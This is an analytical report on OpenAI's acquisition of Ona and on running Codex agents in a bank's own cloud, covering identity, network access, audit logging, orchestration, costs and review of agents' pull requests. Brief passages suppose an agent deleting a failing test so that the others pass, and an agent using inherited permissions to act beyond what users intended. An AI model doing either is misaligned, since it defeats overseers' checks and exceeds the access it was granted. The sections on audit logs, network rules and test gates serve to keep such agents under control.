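The rule has to be exact. OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference* describes rules that accept every identity beginning with certain text. An administrator who used one to admit `bank/payments` might also admit `bank/payments-experiments` by mistake. If the bank deletes a project and another team reuses its name, a rule based on the name could also let the new project in. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Oracle Cloud Infrastructure* recommends matching on identifiers that can't change.

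These OpenAI documents cover access to OpenAI, though, and the bank needs access to its own cloud. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* explains how an automated job on GitHub can exchange a GitHub token for a short-lived OpenAI one. In a related Codex setup, a verified machine can act as one ChatGPT user or service account (an account for a program). The bank could use this setup to run Codex on its own servers without storing an OpenAI key.

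For a Codex Cloud task to prove its identity to AWS, the exchange would have to run in the opposite direction. CodeReport Global describes environment variables and network secrets in the new service but doesn't mention a cloud identity for tasks. A bank should ask OpenAI whether tasks have one before designing its access around it.

### Whose permissions does a tool connection use?

Codex can also work with a system through tool connections. Many of these use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking agents to outside tools and data.

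With MCP, a program called a server sits between Codex and the issue tracker. It gives Codex a list of tools, such as "search issues" and "add a comment", with a description of each. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, and the harness sends the call to the server. The server sends the request to the tracker, typically with a credential it holds, and returns the result as text.

Codex therefore acts with the permissions of whatever credential the server uses. If an engineer connects the tracker with a personal login, Codex may be able to read every issue the engineer can read, including reports of unfixed security flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* warns that an agent can inherit a user's permissions and then do things the user never intended.

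A shared service account avoids borrowing one person's access, but it can let people get information they aren't allowed to see. Suppose the account can read issues for both payments and mortgages. An engineer who isn't allowed to see the mortgage issues could ask Codex to summarise them. To prevent this, the server would have to check who made the request as well as what its own account can do.

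Where the connection starts also matters. In OpenAI's Agents API, an MCP connection can start in the customer's environment or in OpenAI's service. A connection from the bank's environment can reach an internal tracker over the bank's network, and the bank's firewall can block it. If the connection starts at OpenAI, the bank has to make the MCP server reachable from outside. That traffic doesn't pass through the firewall around the agent's machine, so the bank has to control it at the server.

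Administrators can restrict which MCP servers Codex uses. *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026) shows a settings file that permits only listed servers and checks each server's identity as well as its name. This would stop an engineer from adding an unknown server found online, but an approved server could still delete issues if its credential allowed that.

### Joining a private network with Tailscale

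OpenAI has also given agents in its own cloud a route into private networks. The new Codex Cloud supports Tailscale, which sells software that joins chosen machines in any location into one private network, called a tailnet. Tailscale was the only such option at launch. The company wrote on 6 October that OpenAI had built the feature without telling it and had used the same product everyone else gets.

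For the bank, the setup would go like this:

1. An administrator creates a Tailscale key, which lets a machine join the network. OpenAI requires the key to be reusable, because every task has a new virtual machine that must join. It also requires the key to be "ephemeral", so that Tailscale removes each machine after it goes offline.
2. The administrator attaches a tag to the key, such as `tag:codex`. Machines that join with the key then follow the network rules for that tag. Without a tag, they inherit the access of whoever created the key.
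3. The administrator enters the key in the VPN settings of the Codex environment.
4. When a task starts, its machine joins the tailnet and can contact the systems that the rules allow.

Only some traffic works:

| Traffic | Does it work? |
|---|---|
| Web requests over HTTP or HTTPS | Yes |
| Other TCP connections, including most databases | Only through a proxy, using a method called HTTP CONNECT |
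| Private IPv4 addresses elsewhere on the company's network | Yes, if Tailscale has a route to them |
| Names from MagicDNS, Tailscale's own naming system | No |
| UDP, which many voice and video programs use, and ping | No |
| SSH, for running commands on other machines | No |
| Connections from the network into the task's machine | No |

Codex could call an internal web service straight away. Reaching the test database is harder because many database programs don't support connecting through such a proxy, so the bank might need a small forwarding program. The ban on incoming connections would stop a compromised machine elsewhere in the bank from using this route to get into the agent's environment.

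The bigger danger is a new tailnet's default rules, which let every machine connect to every other. This is convenient for a small team linking its own laptops and servers, but Tailscale points out that it could let Codex reach nearly everything on the network. An agent that needed one test database might also reach the payroll server and the machines that release software. It would still need a password for most of them, but internal systems often have weak passwords or none, because their owners assume that only colleagues can connect.

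Adding a tag doesn't fix this, because a rule that lets every machine connect to every other still applies to tagged machines. The bank has to replace the broad rule with narrower ones, for example allowing `tag:codex` to reach only the test database and the package store. Tailscale also recommends tagging the systems that agents reach and setting an expiry date on agents' keys. The key here is reusable, so anyone who stole it could connect their own machine to the bank's network until the key expired or an administrator revoked it.

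Cursor's *Secrets & Network* also suggests using Tailscale to connect its cloud agents to private services, so an agent doesn't have to run inside a company's cloud to use the systems there. With Codex Cloud, though, the code and any database records Codex reads still end up on machines outside the bank.

### What an audit log has to connect

Even when an agent has narrow access, the bank needs to be able to investigate mistakes. Suppose another team finds on Wednesday that its records have disappeared from the test database. The log shows that an account called `test_user` deleted 4,000 rows at 5:12 a.m. on Tuesday. If six agents and 20 engineers share that account, the bank can't tell from the log which of them deleted the rows.

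To trace the deletion, the bank needs records of three things:

- **The request:** who asked for the work, what they asked for and when, including any later instructions or approvals. If a schedule started the task, the log should name the person responsible for the schedule.
- **The action:** which agent session ran which command, on which system, and with what result.
- **The credential:** an identifier for the key or role, what it allowed and who issued it. The log should never contain the secret itself.

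The same task number, or an equivalent identifier, has to appear in all three. In this example, a separate database account for each task would connect the deletion to its task, because the deletion would appear under an account that only one Codex session could use. Narrow credentials therefore help with investigations as well as prevention.

Codex's own logs can cover two parts of this, the request and the action. *Codex Access Tokens* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when an automated job runs Codex with an access token, OpenAI's compliance logs record it under the user's identity, so the bank has a person to ask. But a nightly job could look like the engineer's own work unless the log also records which token it used.

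Codex's open-source *network proxy* can produce a more detailed record of connections. The record includes the account's email address, the model, the destination server, the request method, and whether the proxy allowed the connection. It omits the full web address, which keeps private details out of the log but means an investigator could see that Codex contacted GitHub without knowing which repository it used. It also doesn't identify the credential that Codex presented to the destination.

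A company's privacy settings also affect which records it can look up later. According to OpenAI's *Admin Setup* in spring 2026, Enterprise customers could get zero data retention for Codex on the command line and in code editors. A bank that wants OpenAI to keep nothing has to store its own copy of the requests and commands it may need in an investigation.

Ona describes its coverage more broadly, saying in its runner documentation that audit logs "track every action", but it doesn't list the fields they contain. The phrase could mean only actions in Ona, such as starting an environment or changing a policy, or also every command that Codex runs. Only a record of those commands would help find the 5:12 deletion. Labelling model requests with the engineer's email address links the person to the agent's reasoning, but not to the database account.

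The bank will probably have to combine several logs itself. Tailscale's network flow logs, available on its more expensive plans, could show which machine contacted the database. Because Tailscale removes ephemeral machines once they go offline, the bank would also need its own record of which task used which machine. In November 2026, OpenAI listed agent identity and observability among the controls it uses to run persistent agents internally. If each agent had its own identity, the database log could include it, and the bank wouldn't have to trace the agent from `test_user`.

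## What does it take to run hundreds of agents at once?

The machines needed to upgrade 200 of the bank's services at once would cost a few hundred dollars. Giving 200 agents enough model access and working test systems is harder, and finding people to review everything they produce is hardest.

### What an orchestrator does

One engineer can manage at most about five Codex sessions by hand, according to frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, written by one of the people who built OpenAI's tool for running many agents. Beyond that, a program called an orchestrator has to manage them.

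Suppose the bank wants to move 200 services from Java 17 to Java 25, and each upgrade takes an agent six hours. This is an invented extension of the earlier example. The orchestrator would have six jobs:

1. **Queue the tasks.** It lists the 200 upgrades and holds back any that have to wait for another. If 40 services use the same library, the library goes first.
2. **Create machines.** It requests one for each task, up to a limit, and the remaining tasks wait.
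3. **Start agents.** Each agent gets its repository, instructions and credentials.
4. **Track progress.** It records which agents are working and looks for any that have gone quiet.
5. **Retry failures.** If a machine dies, it tries again after a delay, and waits longer after each further failure.
6. **Remove idle machines.** AWS keeps charging until someone or something stops them.

Tracking is complicated because an agent can finish its turn without finishing the work. OpenAI warns developers that if an environment disconnects partway through, a command can fail even though the turn completes, and the command won't restart automatically. The orchestrator should therefore check the test results before marking an upgrade as done.

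Retries can also duplicate work. If an agent opens a pull request just before its machine fails, its replacement may open another. The orchestrator should check for an existing pull request first and never accidentally assign two agents to the same repository. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to rolling out the updating tool Dependabot across many repositories, recommends a setting that prevents duplicate runs. Removing machines can also go wrong. Ona's release notes include a fix for orphaned machines left in its pools.

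OpenAI already had an orchestrator when it announced the deal. Symphony, which OpenAI released as open source in spring 2026, assigns an agent to every open task on a project board such as Linear. It checks the board for new work and restarts agents that crash or stall, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. A guide hosted by Mintlify advises against using Symphony in production without a security review.

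OpenAI reported that some of its teams merged 500 percent more pull requests with Symphony, or six times as many. It didn't report whether the extra changes were worth making, and teams would also merge more pull requests if they split the same work into smaller pieces.

### Ona's Automations and their limits

Ona's equivalent is called Automations. Ona's *Background automations* describes each one as a mix of instructions for an agent and fixed commands. A person, a schedule or an event such as a new pull request can start it. Ona creates an environment for each repository, where the agent makes its changes, runs the tests and opens a pull request for people to review. The bank can make the full test run one of the fixed commands, so that Codex can't skip it.

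Ona advertises that Automations can work on "hundreds of repos in parallel". Its published limits are lower:

| Limit | Running at once | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One Automation, Core plan | 10 | 50 per run |
| One Automation, Enterprise plan | 25 | 1,000 per run |
| Environments per user, default | 10 | 50 |
| Environments per user, highest setting | 100 | 100 |
| Small AWS runner | 300 | 5,000 |

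So the bank's smallest runner could hold all 200 environments, but one Automation would work on only 25 at a time. The other 175 would wait in a queue, and the whole job would take about 48 hours instead of six. The bank could ask Ona for a higher limit. It might also be able to split the work among eight Automations, since Ona sets the limit for each one separately. But Ona also calls 25 a "system-wide ceiling", so the bank should ask whether splitting the work would help.

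Two days is probably fast enough for a Java upgrade, but it would be riskier if the bank were fixing a security flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

A company that needs more than 300 running environments can switch to Ona's large runner, which starts two copies of the runner service and can add three more. Ona warns that each stopped environment keeps its private network address, so a company with 5,000 environments needs 5,000 addresses even if most are off. It also warns that if hundreds of machines start together, Amazon may not have enough of the chosen type in one group of data centres, so Ona recommends spreading them over at least three groups.

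Ona's *Automation guardrails* describes controls for unattended work. The bank can set a time limit for each upgrade, so an agent that gets stuck on Friday doesn't run all weekend. The guide is also more specific about logs than Ona's general runner documentation. For Automations, Ona records commands, file changes, pull requests and errors.

### Preparing the environment once

Suppose it takes 12 minutes to set up one service on an empty machine, mostly to download libraries and compile code. Repeating this for 200 services takes 40 machine-hours.

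A prebuild avoids repeating the setup. According to Ona's *Prebuilds*, Ona runs the setup once on a temporary machine, takes a snapshot of the container's files and deletes the machine. New environments start from the snapshot and fetch the latest code. Ona's *Warm Pools* gives a start time of 30 to 50 seconds for smaller projects with a prebuild. If each of the bank's environments takes a minute to start, the 12-minute prebuild and 200 starts take about 3.5 machine-hours in total.

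That saves only about $7. DoiT's *AWS EC2 m6i.xlarge* lists a price of $0.192 an hour for the machine in Ona's "Regular" size, which has four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. A better reason to use a prebuild is that it keeps 200 machines from requesting the same libraries from the bank's package store at the same moment.

The saving also depends on all 200 services sharing one prebuild, but Ona makes prebuilds separately for each project. If every service is its own project, the bank needs 200 prebuilds and still uses the 40 machine-hours. Prebuilds would then save machine time only if the bank started several environments from each one, for example when retrying failed upgrades. Otherwise, it could put Java 25 and the common libraries in a container image that all the projects use.

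Ona makes new prebuilds once a day and deletes them after seven days. Any password left on disk during setup would end up in every copy of the prebuild, as with shared environments in the new Codex Cloud.

Ona can also keep a pool of machines running, which cuts startup time to about ten seconds. Each Regular machine in the pool costs about $140 a month if it stays on. The pool is worth the money when an engineer is waiting for an environment, but not when it saves 50 seconds on a six-hour upgrade.

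### What the machines cost

The bank would pay Amazon for every second that a machine is on, whether or not the agent is doing anything. At DoiT's price, which is for Northern Virginia, 200 Regular machines would cost:

| | Machine-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after six hours | 1,200 | $230 |
| Left on for 48 hours | 9,600 | $1,843 |

The extra $1,613 is wasted if the agents finished on the first day. Prices in Frankfurt tend to be somewhat higher, but the ratio would be the same. If Ona stops each machine when its upgrade is done, running 25 agents at a time for two days still costs $230, because the number of machine-hours doesn't change.

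By default, Ona stops a machine after about half an hour without activity. That idle time would add roughly $20 for the 200 machines. The bank still pays for the disks after the machines stop. Ona's *Environment classes* lists an 80 GB disk for the Regular size. At about $0.08 per gigabyte a month, 200 forgotten disks would cost $1,280 a month, more than five times the cost of running the upgrades.

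The bank could cut its $230 cost by more than half with spot machines, which Amazon sells at a discount because it can take them back. If it did, Ona would move the disk to a replacement, but the running tests would stop. DoiT rates this machine type's risk of interruption at over 20 percent, so the bank would risk losing hours of tests to save about $130.

These costs exclude Ona's licence and the model. Machine costs depend on time, while model costs depend mostly on how much text the agents read and write. An agent waiting three hours for tests adds to the machine bill but adds almost nothing to the model bill. If each upgrade used $20 of model usage, an invented figure, the bank would pay $4,000 for the model and $230 for the machines. A bank trying to save money should therefore look first at how much its agents read.

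### What more machines don't fix

Model providers limit how much an organisation can send in a minute. If the bank's limit is enough for 60 busy agents, the provider will refuse requests from the other 140 while their machines keep running. If those agents all retry a minute later, they will exceed the limit again, so an orchestrator should lengthen the delays between retries and vary them at random. Other services have limits too. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) warns that a workflow analysing 50 or more repositories can quickly reach the limits on GitHub's API.

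Shared test systems can fail in a more confusing way. PostgreSQL, a common database, accepts 100 connections by default. If each agent's tests open ten, about ten agents will use them all. The next agent's tests will fail, and that agent may spend an hour looking for a bug in its Java code. Giving each task its own database solves this and stops agents from deleting one another's records. It's harder to make 200 copies of a fraud-checking service that belongs to another company, so tests that need it may have to queue.

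Agents can also make conflicting changes. Suppose two agents find that the same shared library doesn't work with Java 25, and each fixes it differently. Git reports a conflict if they edit the same lines, and someone has to choose between the fixes. But if they edit different lines, Git may combine the changes without reporting a conflict and produce a library that works for neither service. The bank can prevent much of this by having one agent upgrade the library and giving the others no permission to change it.

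### How agents' pull requests fare

Human review is the slowest limit to raise by spending more money. One Ona customer reported that Automations did "90–95% of work" (Ona, 2025). Even if that is right, people still have to do the other 5 to 10 percent. For an upgrade that would take an engineer two working days by hand, that is about 50 to 100 minutes per service, or 160 to 320 hours across 200 services.

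Most research on agents' pull requests uses public GitHub projects, so its findings may not apply to a bank. In those projects, maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies that compared them, one in the same popular repositories and the other using pull requests made with Claude Code and human ones by the same authors in the same projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divided repositories' development into quarters and found that the highest acceptance rate for agents' pull requests in any quarter was 68.2 percent.

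Maintainers reject pull requests for reasons besides bad code. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, started with 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests and examined 326 of the rejected ones by hand. Among the most common causes were failed tests and another pull request that had already fixed the problem. A good orchestrator can prevent some of that duplication. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent. That is a reason for the bank to keep each service's upgrade in its own pull request.

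*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in every month it covered, the median agent pull request merged faster than the median human one. But fewer agent pull requests had any recorded review, although that gap was narrowing. Duma and colleagues found no recorded human review for 61.4 percent of the agent pull requests they studied. So the speed may come mostly from skipping review, though some developers may have read the agent's code before opening the pull request, which wouldn't show up in the data. Time to merge is also a poor measure of effort, since a pull request can wait a day for a reviewer who then reads it in five minutes.

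*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that more review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for human pull requests but a lower chance for agents'. This is probably because reviewers comment more when an agent's change has problems, not because the comments make merging less likely.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) provide the best evidence on defects in *Who Finishes the Job?*. They looked for later pull requests that fixed a merged one within 30 days. They found candidates that edited the same files, labelled a sample by hand and had an AI model judge the rest. When they checked the model's work, 90 percent of the fixes it identified were real.

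| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Later needed a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.10 to 2.39, so agents' odds could be only slightly higher or more than double. At these rates, about seven of the bank's 200 upgrades would need a fix, compared with five if people had done them.

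These pull requests date from the first half of 2025, and today's models are far better. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of tasks, and the method misses any bug that nobody noticed within a month. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how many bugs GPT-6 would introduce, though it is still a good reason to keep reviewing agents' code.

### Getting 200 pull requests through review

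If an engineer spends 20 minutes on each pull request, 200 of them take 67 hours, or more than eight working days. The bank can reduce this by having other checks catch the obvious problems before a person looks:

| Step | In the Java upgrade | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The full tests run on a clean machine | Ona can run them every time, and GitHub can block a merge if they fail |
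| Agent review | Another agent reads each change and looks for mistakes | Ona can start a reviewer for every pull request |
| Human approval | An engineer responsible for the service approves the change | GitHub, if the agent's token can't approve or merge |
| Staged release | A few services go live before the rest | The bank's release system |

An execution platform such as Ona can reliably enforce only the parts that happen on its own machines. It can run the tests, but if Codex deletes a failing test, the rest will pass. The bank could have GitHub require extra approval for any change to the test files. Ona can start a reviewing agent, but it can't ensure that the reviewer notices a mistake, especially if both agents use the same model and miss the same kinds of mistakes. GitHub can require a person's approval, but a tired engineer can approve 50 changes in ten minutes without reading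 them.

The bank would do better to divide that engineer's time unevenly among the pull requests. Ona recommends testing an Automation on one or a few repositories before expanding it, and GitHub's Dependabot guide starts with no more than five repositories per run. The bank could upgrade five services, review every line, correct the instructions and only then start the other 195. If the agents make the same kind of change everywhere, most of the remaining pull requests will look familiar, and reviewers can concentrate on the unusual ones.

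The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, may help identify pull requests that need a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing one. An upgrade that took Codex 30 commits probably deserves a closer look than one that took three.

They also found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The bank could therefore release the first five services and wait a week before releasing more. For each service, it could start by sending 1 percent of payments to the Java 25 version and return them to the old version if errors rise. That would limit the damage from most faults, but someone would still have to correct any payments the new version had already got wrong.

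## Could Codex have gained this without buying Ona?

OpenAI could almost certainly have let companies run Codex in their own clouds without buying Ona. Codex already ran inside Ona when OpenAI and Ona were separate, and Cursor and Anthropic both got their agents onto customers' machines by writing the connecting software themselves. The better argument for the purchase is that it brought in people who had already done this for large, cautious companies.

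Instead of buying Ona, OpenAI could have built its own system, supported Codex on machines from any supplier, or partnered with a company that stayed independent.

### Letting customers choose the machines

Some companies could already run Codex on other suppliers' machines. Coder (2026), an Ona competitor that sells remote developer workspaces, explains how in a setup guide. A company's administrators write a template that sets the machine's tools, network rules and credentials, and every workspace made from it has Codex installed. Coder works on AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and a company's own servers. Ona's customer-run version supports only AWS and Google Cloud, so a bank on Azure would need Coder or something like it.

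Coder was mainly offering the command-line version of Codex, though. Coder asked OpenAI to let companies run the rest, including background agents, on any infrastructure they trust, as Cursor allows. Coder has an interest in this, since an open system would bring it customers, while the purchase strengthens its competitor. But the request was reasonable. OpenAI would have had to build the link between Codex and the outside machine, and customers would have kept their choice of supplier.

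Support would have been harder. If Codex stopped at 5 a.m. in a Coder workspace on an Amazon machine, the bank might have to call OpenAI, Coder and Amazon, and each could blame the other two.

### What Cursor and Anthropic built

Cursor released its version on 25 March 2026, according to Cursor's *Self-hosted Cloud Agents*. That was eleven weeks before OpenAI announced the Ona deal. Bazzi, in *Run cloud agents in your own infrastructure*, describes how it works:

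1. The customer starts a small program, called a worker, on one of its machines. The worker opens an encrypted connection out to Cursor, so the firewall doesn't have to let anything in.
2. When someone assigns a task, Cursor's cloud service asks a model what to do first.
3. Cursor sends the resulting command to the worker, which runs it and returns the output.
4. Cursor gives the output to the model and asks for the next step.

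Bazzi writes that customers' code and build artifacts "never leave your environment". Like Ona's similar claim, this omits the code that the model reads. In *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*, Pertschuk describes a later version more carefully, saying that output sent back to Cursor may contain code and that Cursor may store transcripts of the agent's work.

Some regulated companies accept this. Money Forward, a financial services provider with strict security requirements, told Cursor it was building a way for nearly 1,000 engineers to use these agents to create pull requests from Slack.

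The later version, which Cursor had released by early September, can start machines as requests arrive and can snapshot and stop idle ones. Customers can run it on machines from eight partners, including AWS, Cloudflare, E2B and Coder.

In May 2026, Anthropic began letting customers supply the sandbox for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as possible providers. Anthropic added self-hosted environments for Claude Code on 7 August, according to *Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives* (Kazue, 2026). OpenAI completed its purchase of Ona three days later.

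In Anthropic's design, a runner on the customer's machine picks up a task from Anthropic's queue, copies the repository and starts Claude Code there. The files and secrets stay on that machine, but the conversation, including any code Claude reads, goes to Anthropic, which stores the transcript so people can resume the session from another device. According to Anthropic's documentation, this is true even if the customer gets the model from Amazon Bedrock.

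| | Codex in Ona | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in the customer's cloud | Summer to autumn 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 7 August 2026, still in beta in November |
| Where commands run | Customer's machine | Customer's machine | Customer's machine |
| Where the agent's loop runs | Customer's machine | Cursor's cloud | Customer's machine |
| Who receives the code the agent reads | The chosen model provider | Cursor | Anthropic, even with Bedrock |

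A bank that wants Amazon to be the only AI supplier that sees its code can arrange that with Ona, but not with Cursor or Claude Code. This advantage comes from Ona's design, which predates the deal. Because the Codex harness is also open source, the bank could have benefited without OpenAI buying Ona.

Ona also does more of the maintenance. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* recommends the hosted service for most companies, and warns that those running their own machines should assign engineers to setup and upkeep. Those companies have to build and update the runner's image, which Ona does for its customers.

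OpenAI could probably have built the basic connection too. It released its Agents API, which accepts a customer's own sandbox, a month after the deal closed, so it had probably done most of that work without Ona's staff. The deal also took 60 days to close, so buying wasn't instant.

### Partnering with an independent supplier

E2B rents out sandboxes and will run them inside a customer's account on AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, which it calls "bring your own cloud" (BYOC). For the bank's Java upgrade, E2B would set up and monitor a group of machines in an AWS account the bank had created for the purpose. E2B says the sandbox templates, snapshots and logs stay in the customer's network, while it receives anonymised figures such as processor and memory use. The sandboxes can also pause and resume running programs, which Ona doesn't guarantee.

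E2B distinguishes this from self-hosting, in which the customer operates the software. It offers an open-source version for self-hosting, but only on a single machine.

Cursor's arrangement with E2B shows what a partnership could look like. E2B's *Cursor* describes a dispatcher program that watches for new Cursor tasks and creates a separate sandbox for each one. Cursor still runs the agent's loop in its own cloud and sends the commands to the sandbox. OpenAI could have offered Codex customers the same arrangement with E2B, Ona, Coder or all three.

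OpenAI uses partners to sell Codex. Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy* describes IBM's commitment to build OpenAI's tools into a platform that 130,000 of its consultants use. A partner that runs the machines is a bigger risk, because if it fails, Codex stops working for the customers who rely on it. A competitor could also buy it. On 30 August 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* carried a Reuters report that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, which now belongs to SpaceX. If OpenAI had left Ona independent, a competitor could have bought it in the same way. Neither OpenAI nor Ona gave this as a reason for the deal, but a competitor buying Ona is one of the few risks that only ownership could prevent.

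### The case for buying

Ona had 79 people, according to the InfoWorld article *OpenAI buys Ona to help rein in AI agents* (2026). The team was experienced and already had a product running at large institutions. Ona quotes an unnamed customer that first used the product to give thousands of outside developers a workspace, but agents later became the bigger use. OpenAI would have had to take a new system through every such company's security review from the beginning.

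OpenAI and Ona also had "multiple shared customers", in OpenAI's words. The number could be small, but even a few would help, because they had already approved both suppliers and could quickly tell OpenAI what didn't work.

Ownership should also speed up integration. Suppose the bank wants its engineers to start a task in the Codex phone app and have it run on the bank's own AWS machines. That requires changing the app, the sign-in system and the runner together. One team inside OpenAI can change all three, whereas two partner companies would have to agree on the design and on who pays for it.

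Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC thought the deal could be good for OpenAI because OpenAI lacked secure environments of this kind, though he said of Ona's technology, "I don't know how good it is, to be honest". He guessed a price of $450 million to $500 million, based on 30 times Ona's 2026 revenue, which he supposed might reach $15 million. IDC put Ona's 2025 revenue at roughly $7 million. Dayaratna called the $15 million figure generous, and his alternatives of $10 million or $12 million would give a price of $300 million to $360 million at the same multiple.

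If the guess of $450 million is close, OpenAI would have paid about $5.7 million for each of Ona's employees, and it could have hired many engineers with that money instead. At that price, the purchase makes sense only if OpenAI put a high value on saving time or on Ona's position with large customers.

### What happened to Claude on Ona

Ona advertised itself as model-agnostic, but its own agent relied heavily on Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. This reliance became a problem once OpenAI was buying the company.

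Before the deal closed, Anthropic told Ona that it would end Ona's access to Claude models that week. According to Ona, Anthropic linked the decision to the planned acquisition. Ona immediately removed its Claude-based agent from Ona Cloud and moved customers' existing Automations to the closest OpenAI model. It told customers they didn't need to do anything, but anyone who had tuned their instructions for Claude would have been wise to check the results.

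Enterprise customers with their own Anthropic keys could keep using them, but Ona advised them to switch to Codex because it wasn't confident that Anthropic would continue to allow this.

Ona's documentation shows how the options changed:

| Date | Support for Claude in Ona's own agent |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Ona recommended Claude Sonnet models through Amazon Bedrock |
| April 2026 | Ona also described how to use Claude through Google's Vertex service |
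| July 2026 | Enterprise customers could use Claude through Bedrock, according to Ona's *AWS Bedrock*, but Ona allowed custom model providers only "by exception" |
| November 2026 | Ona no longer accepted new direct connections to Anthropic or Google, though customers could edit existing ones |

These changes affect the model behind Ona's built-in agent. An Ona environment is still a computer, and Ona said in its notice about Anthropic that customers could run Claude Code, OpenCode and other agents there. So customers could still install a competing agent, but they lost much of the built-in support for using one.

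Anthropic made the decision to cut Ona off, but OpenAI had good reason to expect it. Anthropic had pulled Claude from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, after news of Windsurf's acquisition talks with OpenAI, as The Decoder reported. Windsurf got less than five days' notice of that June 2025 cutoff, according to The State of AI. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said at the time that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. An ordinary partnership might well have left Ona with both companies' models. Losing Claude is the clearest drawback of the purchase for Ona's existing customers.

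Ona promised to stay committed to choice and wrote that tools should win on quality, without locking competitors out. A few weeks after completing the purchase, OpenAI was preparing to cut off Cursor.

### How hard would it be to leave?

The Spanish website TIC's en la Web made the strongest objection to the deal the day after the announcement. Its article *OpenAI compra Ona* (2026) argues that OpenAI sells customers control but wants them never to leave its orchestration. The more a company adapts its environments to Codex and Ona, the harder it is to leave, because it would have to move its workflows, credentials and accumulated context. The article also predicts exclusive integrations and bundled prices. A post on Mozilla.ai's blog, *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, argues more generally that the companies building leading models now lock developers in through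 stored state and the systems that run agents, as well as through the models themselves.

The bank could easily move some of this. Its code is on GitHub, the configuration files describe what each environment needs, and the Codex harness can run elsewhere. A two-day Java upgrade leaves little behind except a pull request. The bank would have more trouble moving its Automations, its Veto rules and the records its auditors rely on, because it built all of those around Ona.

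The bank's choice of replacement also matters. Cursor is independent of OpenAI, but a Cursor customer who depended on GPT models had reason to worry in August. A supplier such as E2B, which provides the machine and lets the customer choose the agent, is safer from this kind of dispute. A bank that wants to stay free to switch suppliers could pay E2B or Coder for machines and buy models separately, but it would have to connect them itself.

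### Was it about Anthropic, or the share listing?

OpenAI was open about wanting to sell to large companies. Its announcement said Ona's team would help "scale Codex to more enterprises worldwide". It didn't mention Anthropic or any plan to go public. Those explanations came from reporters, analysts and critics.

Most of the commentators thought OpenAI was trying to catch up with Claude Code. The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud* calls the deal an "enterprise land grab", and Techzine also saw it as an answer to Google's and Microsoft's agent platforms. Jason Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy said in the InfoWorld article that OpenAI had lost a lot of ground to Anthropic, and that without a stronger offer for corporate developers, either company's model could become just another one that customers easily replace. If he is right, the purchase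 was attractive partly because it removed a neutral platform on which customers could easily replace Codex.

Most of these analysts commented within a day of the announcement, and none claimed to know what OpenAI had discussed, so their agreement doesn't prove much.

The research firm Gartner suggested more specifically that OpenAI seemed to be responding to the self-hosted sandboxes Anthropic had launched in May. This is only just possible given the dates. Ona's chief executive wrote that a sale hadn't been on his mind three months before the announcement, which puts the talks between mid-March and early June. Anthropic's launch came at most six weeks before the announcement, when the talks may already have started. Cursor's release in late March fits these dates at least as well.

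The listing theory also depends on timing. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed documents for a possible share sale. According to TIC's en la Web, OpenAI filed on 8 June, three days before it announced the deal. The writer thinks this was no coincidence, because investors would want to hear about recurring income from agents that work for days inside big companies. But OpenAI must have been preparing both the filing and the purchase for weeks or months, so their becoming public in the same week is weak evidence that one caused the other. Ona's own revenue would hardly show in the accounts of a company with a rumoured valuation of more than $850 billion, so the purchase could help the listing only by raising what investors expect Codex to earn.

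## How much of what OpenAI promised has reached Codex?

By December 2026, most of what OpenAI promised in June existed, but no single product had all of it. The new Codex Cloud keeps working after the user closes their laptop, but it runs only on OpenAI's machines. A company that wants Codex to run in its own cloud has to buy Ona's Enterprise plan or write its own software around OpenAI's Agents API.

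### The release of the new Codex Cloud

OpenAI announced the service on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference. It was one of more than 20 launches that day, and *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) did not include it among the five that mattered most. The next day, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, said, "You can finally close your laptop now and your agents will keep working."

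The word "finally" is misleading, because tasks in the earlier Codex cloud never depended on a laptop. A Chinese report on the event, 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), more accurately listed the cloud service among updates to existing products.

Tailscale wrote on 6 October that Codex Cloud was still rolling out to paying users. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, it is open to the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Education plans, subject to the rollout and to each organisation's settings. The Free and Go plans include Codex but not Codex Cloud.

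Cloud access is off by default on the Enterprise plan, although a bank that had already turned it on for the earlier service keeps that setting. Once it is on, engineers can create environments for themselves, but creating one for colleagues to share needs another permission, which is also off by default. These defaults are sensible because a shared environment can pass one engineer's saved login to everyone who uses it.

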